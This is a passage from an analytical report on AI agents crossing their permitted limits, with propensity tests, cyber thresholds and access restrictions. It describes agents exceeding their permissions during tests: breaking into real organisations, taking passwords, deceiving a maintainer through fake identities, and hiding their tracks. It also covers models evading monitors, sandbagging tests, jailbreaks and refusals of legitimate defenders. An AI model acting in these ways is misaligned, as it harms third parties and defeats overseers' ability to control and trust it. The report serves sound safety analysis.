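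Not every company includes the category. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks in 2025, Cohere's excluded risks from autonomy and self-replication. Cohere said that studies of these risks were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", whereas most companies gave no reason for the risks they left out. The studies' limitations are a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the danger, but a developer doesn't need a mature theory to record whether its agents exceed their permissions.

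### No malicious user is needed

Unlike misuse, control bypass doesn't require a person who intends harm. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to repair its slow booking system. The agent doesn't have permission to restart a database, so it uses an administrator's password it found in an old file. This is an intrusion, even though nobody at the hospital wanted one.

Identity checks would not have prevented this, because the hospital is who it claims to be. Banning its account would punish the victim. The customers a developer has checked most carefully may face a greater risk, since OpenAI gives approved defenders versions of its models that refuse fewer cyber requests. The European Commission includes AI models in its definition of "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

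Restricting access still helps, because a powerful agent has fewer opportunities to bypass its controls if 1,000 organisations can use it instead of 100,000. But the benefit comes from using the agent less, and would be much the same if the developer chose its customers at random.

### Propensity matters as well as ability

The number of times a model crosses its limits depends on how often it tries as well as how often it succeeds:

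expected crossings = tasks × chance of trying × chance of success

In misuse, the attacker decides whether to try, so a capability test measures much of what depends on the model. In control bypass, the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds both depend on the model. Suppose one model tries to cross a limit once in 100,000 tasks and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while another tries once in 1,000 tasks and succeeds in 30%. The first would look more dangerous on a hacking test, but over a million tasks it would cross a limit about 9 times and the second about 300 times.

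Propensity is also harder to measure. Testers have to give the model ordinary tasks and see whether it crosses a limit, because telling it to cross one would measure its ability instead. If it crosses no limits in 1,000 tasks, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, it would cross limits about 3,000 times in a million tasks.

Even this conclusion depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. Suppose a model crosses limits in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and crosses none in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. The EU Code therefore calls for "external validity", meaning evidence that a test result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. One way to provide it is to document how the test environment differs from the real world.

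A model could also deliberately do badly in hacking tests, but testers can respond with direct instructions, a better scaffold or extra training. In a propensity test, such measures would change the behaviour the testers are trying to observe.

Meta has published example limits for propensity. Once a model passes certain ability checks, it should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. If the second score is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, a model could pass while misbehaving in half of them. Meta says it may revise these figures. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers mostly describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, and set no limit on how often it does so.

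### Harm can come before release

A model may already be running commands on its developer's computers during training, before it has any customers. Meta expects catastrophic cyberattacks to come mainly from hostile use of models it has deployed, but it considers loss of control about equally likely in any kind of deployment, including use by its own staff. California requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must send the state a summary every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

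OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company's protections change from one stage to the next. During training, when OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. The company believes it is responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Once staff use a model for practical work, OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that involves tools.

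The timing of harm does not by itself justify a separate category, because a cyber threshold can also apply before release, as OpenAI's Critical level does. A stronger reason is that a model can do damage inside a company without being an exceptional hacker, if staff have given it broad permissions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines internal loss of control by whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to a company's code. An agent with permission to edit that code could cause this loss of control without breaking into anything, and a hacking test would not reveal the risk.

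### Other safeguards depend on control

A developer's defences against misuse rely on accurate tests, working monitors and secure model parameters. If a model hides its abilities during tests, the developer may rate its cyber capabilities too low. If it disables a monitor, the developer may also miss harmful use by customers. If it copies its own parameters to an outside computer, whoever controls that computer can run it without the developer's filters or account bans. The European Commission lists the ability to trigger other risks as one characteristic of systemic risks.

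Suppose refusal training blocks 90% of harmful requests and a monitor catches 90% of the rest, so 1% get through. If the model evades the monitor completely, 10% get through, even though the model refuses as often as before and is no better at hacking.

This argument is stronger for cyberattacks with a company's most capable models than for phishing, which criminals can already write with unmonitored open-weight models.

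### Could a single cyber category cover both?

Breaking out of a sandbox takes the same skills as breaking into a bank, so a sceptic might argue that a cyber threshold is enough to cover both. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) gives this argument some support. It reports that experts think the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion may already have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's policies required a temporary pause in development. If so, the existing rules could have dealt with the danger.

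The overlap in skills is a good reason to share test results. A developer should assume that a model with a very high cyber rating can get out of an ordinary sandbox. But the rating doesn't indicate whether the model would try to get out without being told to, and some ways of escaping control don't require hacking. Meta, for example, tests whether a model can do a second, conflicting task alongside its assigned one and do both well. A model with this ability could do something harmful while its assigned work looked normal.

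The safeguards also differ. Against cyber misuse, Meta lists refusals, identity controls, rate limits and monitoring for abuse. For loss of control, it plans safety cases, better detection before and after deployment, and research into keeping models easy to monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing needs and is mandatory for its most capable training runs. A company worried only about malicious customers would have little reason to pay for monitoring during training, before customers can use the model.

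### Do the known cases come only from faulty tests?

Another objection is that the best-known cases involve agents pursuing goals that people gave them, in tests that people had set up badly. The models that reached Hugging Face were in a hacking evaluation, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports growing evidence that leading models can plan and conduct attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially when safeguards are lowered. Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

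However, an agent can cross a limit while pursuing a goal that somebody else chose, as the one at the hospital did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CSIS also cites a timeline of an earlier episode, in which models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and responded by coordinating exploits and cheating, although nobody had told them to hack anything. The setup was faulty in that case too, but ordinary companies also make configuration mistakes, so a limit that holds only when nobody makes one provides little protection.

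Given this objection, these cases don't show how often a model with its normal safeguards would cross a limit while working for an ordinary customer, or whether any model has a lasting goal of escaping control. According to the House of Lords Library, the research service of the UK parliament's upper house, experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. Developers can track control bypass without settling that dispute, because models have already crossed their limits.

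### The missing threshold

The lack of an agreed threshold is a more serious problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* likewise argues that policymakers have no "actionable, shared understanding" of the term. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improving AI, and Meta calls its analysis of the threats nascent. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically described open research questions instead of specific safeguards.

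Without a threshold for control bypass, a developer can keep reporting worrying behaviour and never have to stop developing or deploying the model. Merging control bypass with cyber would not solve this, because cyber thresholds are also vague and would not cover an agent that crossed a limit without hacking.

A threshold based on events may be easier to define than one based on ability. For example, a company could commit to stopping a training run after any unauthorised connection to the internet, whatever the model's test scores. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At the lowest, nobody has observed any sign of loss of control in research, testing or normal use. Officials could use such a scale to decide which signs to look for, but they would still have to decide what a developer must do at each level.

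### Accidents and intent

The category also includes both agents that misunderstand an instruction and agents that deceive their monitor. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi criticises a similar grouping in the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. An earlier version listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, but the new one puts both under "failures originating with GPT", separate from harmful instructions by users or developers and manipulation by third parties.

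Whether an agent is confused or deceptive matters little for containment, since a network without an internet connection stops both. It matters more afterwards, because a developer may be able to correct a misunderstanding with clearer instructions, while deception makes the model's other test results less trustworthy. Investigators may also need time to establish which one occurred, so it makes sense to record both in one category and divide it later.

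SB 53 partly follows this approach. It covers evasion of control whatever the cause, but makes deception reportable even if it has harmed nobody. For crimes such as theft, the test is whether the conduct would have been a crime if a human had committed it, so nobody has to decide whether a model can intend anything. Meta also distinguishes between disabling a monitor and behaving in a way that the monitor doesn't detect, because these require different abilities and different safeguards.

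### Four hard cases

CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. The table applies a similar distinction to four invented cases.

| | Model does what its user asked | Model crosses a limit on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | A criminal jailbreaks a model and tells it to attack a company. It attacks only that company. | A criminal tells an agent to rob a company. The agent also disables the developer's monitoring, which he did not ask for. |
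| No malicious user | A security team asks an agent to test "our network". It follows a forgotten connection and attacks a supplier's server, which the instructions do not mention. | A security team tells an agent to test three servers and touch nothing else. It takes a password from a fourth to finish the job. |

The case of the jailbroken model is better treated as misuse, because the criminal defeated its refusal training and the model then did what he asked. Stronger refusals, account monitoring and a ban all address it. The case is still hard to classify, because the model crossed a limit its developer had trained into it. California's wording is ambiguous here, since the model has escaped the control of its developer but not of its user.

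If an AI agent disables monitoring while carrying out a criminal's cyberattack, the incident counts as both a cyberattack and a control bypass. Banning the criminal would end his attack, but the same model might disable monitoring again while working for someone else.

The people who wrote the instructions bear much of the fault in the case of the forgotten connection. Still, a careful human tester would have asked before attacking another company's server. According to thezvi, OpenAI expects its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and to ask for clarification when they need it. By that standard, the agent crossed an implied limit, and the case belongs in the right-hand column. Two developers could therefore report different numbers of crossings for identical behaviour if only one counts implied limits.

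The agent that takes the password is the clearest case of control bypass. The case involves no malicious user, requires almost no hacking skill and may have caused no damage, so it would not meet a cyber threshold. But the agent disobeyed the team's explicit instruction, and the fourth server could have contained patients' records.

Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into the table because an outsider's hidden instructions make an honest user's agent exceed a limit. Checking the user's identity doesn't help, but restricting the agent's permissions can reduce the damage even if the agent follows the instructions.

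## How often do models cross the limits set for them?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often models cross their limits in ordinary use. In tests designed to induce violations, the share of runs in which models crossed their limits has ranged from zero to well over half, depending on the model and the test. In 2026, models being tested broke into real organisations' systems several times. These incidents prove that control bypass happens outside simulations, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

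### Real targets attacked during tests

The first case to become public was the July breach of Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Forrester, a research firm, says they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

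Early accounts described the models as stealing the test's answers, but METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the incident as centred on unusually difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI has since added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run. It also requires new models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended, before employees can use them.

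On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It found the cases by searching 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Claude was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic has since described what each model did. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security vendor's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. It may have stopped only by chance, because it usually continued the attack when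 Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

Anthropic's first search missed some runs. In August, staff collecting records to share with METR found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. They then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. Anthropic notified everyone affected and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

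AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, while seven models were attempting two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread over ten of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

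The same agent contacted other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left online and notify the users they had contacted. It also decided to restrict internet access in its ranges and add monitoring that can block an action during a run.

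Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website during a test by Irregular, after another configuration error. OpenAI said the model had believed the website was part of the simulation. On 5 August, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites this case alongside the others. According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files.

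### From incidents to rates

AISI's incident allows a rough comparison between models, because it is known how many runs each of the main two had. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Sol's two actions both came from one run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
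| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 10% to 36% if the runs are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the number of actions is an even less reliable measure of frequency than the number of runs.

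The rate seems far lower in Anthropic's figures. The three incidents it disclosed in July involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. That is six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time.

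These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The 141,006 runs cover many tasks and models, and presumably few of them involved both an open connection and a task the model could not solve by permitted means. The simulation recreated that combination every time. Suppose one task in 10,000 creates this situation and a model crosses a limit in 80% of those cases. It would then cross a limit in 0.008% of all tasks, or 80 in a million. A developer could halve that rate by making the model half as likely to cross a limit in such situations, or by making the situations half as common.

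The conditions were also unusually permissive, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents then attacked real targets. The instructions also contributed. They named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI, they did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope.

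Willison is right that this set-up made trouble likely. It gave models the opportunity to exceed their scope, but it doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 took that opportunity so often. Some agents exceeded the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The five other models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs, although they may have been less able to.

The incidents are limited evidence about products on sale. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three it disclosed in July.

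### How testers score propensity

Real incidents are rare and their causes differ, so testers set up situations in which a model could exceed its limits. They give the model an ordinary task and place something useful outside its permitted scope. They run the task many times, and a person or another model reads the records to identify the runs in which the model went outside that scope. The score is the share of runs in which it did.

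OpenAI built one such test after the Hugging Face breach. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which the agent has to break into an assigned target to find a flag, and hid a second flag in a separate system nearby. Reaching the second flag takes enough effort that an agent would be unlikely to do it by accident. A model that respects its limits should leave the second system alone, even if it keeps failing at the assigned problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

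The table compares this result with others that OpenAI published for the same two models.

| Situation | What counts as crossing the line | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just refused a command | Repeating or getting round the refused action | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or policy warning blocks a work task | Looking for another way to do it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task with a planted target nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
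| A message board with instructions to misbehave | Following those instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace software with ambiguous instructions | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra did better in every row, but the results also differ between rows in ways that a single rate for "crossing limits" would hide. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past a warning 64% of the time, but tried to get past a refusal by a second model only 5% of the time. The refusal came with an instruction not to attempt similar actions, which may explain much of the gap.

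Clear rules also helped in the workplace test. When OpenAI gave the models its usual policy on when to ask for the user's approval, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so most of its remaining errors had some other cause.

Hacking skill does not predict these scores well. AISI separately analysed cheating in its hacking tests and found that every model tried to cheat in some runs, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with ability. One model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert.

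### Why two tests of Astra disagree

The two models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's simulation. Before Astra's release, AISI gave models difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. It then counted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. In this test, the software was open-source projects that were not part of the challenge. According to Help Net Security, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

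Both tests were run with safeguards off, and both relied mainly on an implied limit. OpenAI expected the model to know that the planted system was off limits, while AISI did not state in the main version of its test whether the internet was in scope. An unclear limit therefore can't by itself explain why Astra never crossed the limit in one test but often did in the other. The tests differed in at least four other ways.

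The first difference is the model's incentive to cross its limits. OpenAI's planted target gave the model a way to cheat, much like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this situation, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned not to steal a test's answers without learning to leave outside software projects alone when using them would help it reach the answer.

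The scoring rules also differed. OpenAI counted substantial attacks whether or not they succeeded, whereas AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks, so it depends partly on the model's skill. If both models had attempted attacks in 32% of runs, and Astra had completed 91% of its attempts but Sol only 20%, Astra would have completed attacks in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, because AISI found that Astra also took unsanctioned actions more often, including creating fake identities to deceive developers.

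Astra often asked for permission before attacking, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is better than not asking, but a careful employee would not take an automated reply as permission to attack another organisation.

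The environments also differed in how real they were. In AISI's test, other language models generated every response, including the behaviour of the simulated internet and its users. A model that detected this could reasonably infer that an attack would hurt nobody.

More explicit instructions greatly reduced the attack rate in AISI's test. OpenAI reports an earlier set of AISI's results, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 95% interval for the lower rate extends to about 1.4%. AISI was still running experiments when OpenAI published those results, so its later figure of 29.2% may come from a different set of scenarios.

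OpenAI has good evidence that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to cheat or push past a refusal, but AISI has good evidence that this improvement does not extend to every kind of limit. The exception AISI found matters because, outside a simulation, the victims would have been people unconnected with the task.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better than usual if it suspects a trap, and worse if it believes everything around it is fake. OpenAI's planted target could have made models suspect a trap, and AISI's simulated internet could have made them believe nothing was real, which would widen the gap between the two results.

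Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that, at the highest reasoning effort, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. At the next level down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often expressed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had little time for testing.

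A model's statement that it is in a simulation does not always explain its behaviour. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of an exercise. It later withdrew that conclusion for Mythos 5 after restarting the model at various points in its run and changing the evidence it saw. Signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

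In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the events leading up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls the original model's reasoning biased, meaning that it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AISI's incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its victims were not real. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat a crossed limit as important evidence even if the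 model had described its surroundings as simulated.

That advice is sound for deciding whether a model needs more work, but a rate measured in a simulation still can't be taken as the rate in real use. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. Nobody knows how many of those attacks they would have carried out against a system they believed was real.

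### The closest figure to ordinary use

OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra behaves in everyday work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. A language model simulated the computer tools' responses, and a monitor rated each ending for misbehaviour.

The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%, or about one task in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%, or about one in 740). Serious misbehaviour is something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. The difference between the models is too large to put down to chance, although the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials. It flagged neither model for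 the worst category, misbehaviour as part of a broader plan.

These rates are much lower than those in the tests designed to tempt models, as one would expect from ordinary work. They are based on use by OpenAI's own staff, whose tasks and permissions may differ greatly from a customer's. They also cover only the last turn of each conversation, so they could miss problems that develop over a long run.

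Recognizing the test had less effect here than in Apollo's study. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This exclusion would miss tasks in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI used a monitor that looked for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's. Its system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models and less likely to reveal misbehaviour in what it writes. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more cases. Astra also did better in tests that judged its actions, so the improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller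 than the fall in flags suggests.

OpenAI says the findings behind its warning about monitoring come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. Astra's actions can also reveal misbehaviour, and OpenAI expects monitors to catch many highly destructive actions without reading the model's reasoning. Subtle misbehaviour is harder to identify that way because it can look like an honest mistake.

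If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident that its present monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. A fall in recorded crossings would then be harder to interpret, because models could be respecting their limits more often or developers could be noticing fewer violations.

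## What stands between a high test score and real harm?

A model that can break into a test network causes harm only if someone uses it against a real network and the attack succeeds. Mathur quotes AISI on the barriers that remain after Zero Energy, a test with safeguards off and no live defenders. Developers' safeguards and monitoring may stop an attacker from using the model. The attacker also has to get into the victim's network, then avoid or outrun any security team that is watching. These barriers vary widely in strength, since nobody monitors an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer and many organisations have no security team.

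### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, researchers at Cisco Systems, argued in 2025 that hacking tests measure only part of the risk. In other fields, a risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A hacking test identifies a hazard and gives some idea of frequency, since attackers prefer tools that work. But frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. They have reason to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little expertise, or gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who could not attack before.

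Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite research on adversarial examples as a warning. These are inputs, such as images, that someone has altered slightly to make an AI system misread them. One founding paper on the subject had more than 7,700 citations, yet they knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the main technique to cause harm, and people who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead.

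Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their framework on chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. Three leading models of the time answered at least 90 of 100 such questions, and 33% to 55% of their answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots helped people learn known techniques faster, but did not let them attack many more victims, and a complete beginner still could not carry out an attack from start to finish. The test had no questions about gaining initial access or moving through a network.

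### How the argument has held up

Lukošiūtė and Swanda named developments that would raise their estimate. One was an open-weight model without safety training that answered far more of their questions correctly. Another was a freely available tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. ARTEX comes close to being such a tool. The table compares their judgements about chatbots with later evidence about agents.

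| Factor | Judgement in 2025, for chatbots | Later evidence, for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and scale | Modest gains in speed | GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations with a few minutes of human attention for hours of work |
| Ease of use | Users need technical knowledge | The FBI says ARTEX needs minimal expertise, but its best-documented users were experienced |
| Getting past defences | No change | ARTEX is conspicuous; GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 evasion challenges in tests |
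| New kinds of attack | Known techniques, only faster | Microsoft found no new techniques in ARTEX; GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in tests |

The judgement about scale no longer holds for agents, and by Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own criteria the risk is now higher than they estimated. The judgement about beginners has not clearly failed. The most worrying entries in the last two rows come from tests, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned against treating as a measure of risk.

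Their argument has held up best for phishing. Attackers have adopted AI widely since 2025, yet phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's data has barely changed. This makes it less likely that slow adoption explains the lack of change, and more likely that something other than writing the messages limits phishing, at least for attacks on organisations up to late 2025.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also considered the objection that nobody can predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so testers should measure many of them as an early warning. They replied that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection looks stronger after 2026. AISI's tests showed that a model could take over a hardened network before anyone had documented such an attack by criminals. The NCSC used the result to urge companies to prepare, so a test can justify precautions even if it doesn't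 estimate harm.

### What refusal rates measure

OpenAI's jailbreak figures measure the first barrier, its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of jailbreak requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. At those rates, Astra would comply with 8 or 9 of every 100 requests, about a fifth as many as Sol's 41.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests may work every time and others never. OpenAI's other protections include classifiers (programs that recognise harmful use), searches of past activity, and a team on call at all hours to investigate new jailbreaks. Its monitoring of higher-risk accounts can connect evidence from several conversations, so each failed attempt may bring the attacker closer to losing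 his account.

OpenAI ran these tests itself. Its announcement mentions outside testing but gives no results, and the company was still working with others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. AISI had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested up to December 2025. That finding predates Astra and doesn't show how much effort a bypass would take now, but it is a reason not to treat a 91.5% refusal rate as a guarantee.

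A refusal rate also depends on which requests the testers choose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda measured how often the same three models complied with different kinds of request:

| Model | Openly criminal requests from an existing test | Their own tasks, with the criminal purpose stated | Their own tasks, asked as ordinary technical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% |
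| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% |

The models are old, but the problem remains. A system administrator might have good reasons to ask many of the questions in the last column, such as how to erase a disk permanently. Refusing them all would make a model useless to administrators, but answering them will sometimes help a criminal. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse.

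Claude's refusals did not stop the group GTG-1002, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected it. Such monitoring limits how long an attacker can use a model, which helps less if the attacker needs only a few hours.

### Restricted access and the defenders it leaves out

OpenAI also limits who can use its models for advanced security work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes the two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's main models, and Daybreak Red gives vetted teams specialised cyber models. Thousands of people at about 2,000 approved organisations use the programme to review code, find flaws, write fixes and analyse suspicious activity.

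Daybreak has approved only a small share of the organisations that need protection. In the year to August 2026, a single NCSC warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, more than four times the number Daybreak had approved. This comparison understates Daybreak's reach, because more than 35 security products and services also pass its benefits on to their customers. OpenAI has also started a pilot with training for public bodies and water systems in more than 40 American states, where such organisations seldom employ a full-time security analyst.

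A model may refuse to do work for defenders outside the programme that it would do for an approved team. OpenAI expected more of this friction at Astra's launch than it ultimately wanted, including in some work that seems unrelated to security. It did not estimate in its announcement how often this would occur.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 92% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would stop 92 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate requests for each malicious one. A developer might accept that ratio for requests to attack a power station but not for requests to fix a website.

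Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictive policy on these models makes everyone less safe. In his view, attackers already have capable open-weight models and are unlikely to rely heavily on closed ones, where dedicated teams will watch and block them. Restrictions would therefore mainly limit defenders. He proposes making the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response.

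The evidence on which models attackers choose is mixed. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that the FBI analysed, as Saxe would expect. But some attackers evidently prefer a better model to a more private one. GTG-1002 used Claude, and CrowdStrike says the main suspect in the South Korean thefts did too.

Saxe's argument also depends on how far closed models are ahead. Restricting GPT-6 Astra denies criminals an advantage only until they can download something as good. After that, refusing it to a hospital's security team protects nobody. Saxe wrote in July, before Astra's release, and in December the NCSC still expected open models not to match it until 2027. The case for restricting Astra was therefore stronger than the case for restricting the models available when he wrote, but it will weaken as open models improve.

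Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to some of its most advanced models. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* reports that Anthropic had to disable a version of Mythos as a result. Unlike Daybreak's approval process, a rule based on nationality excludes foreign hospitals along with foreign criminals.

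### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that closed models' lead over open models had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. AISI measured the lag as the time between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open model that performed about as well.

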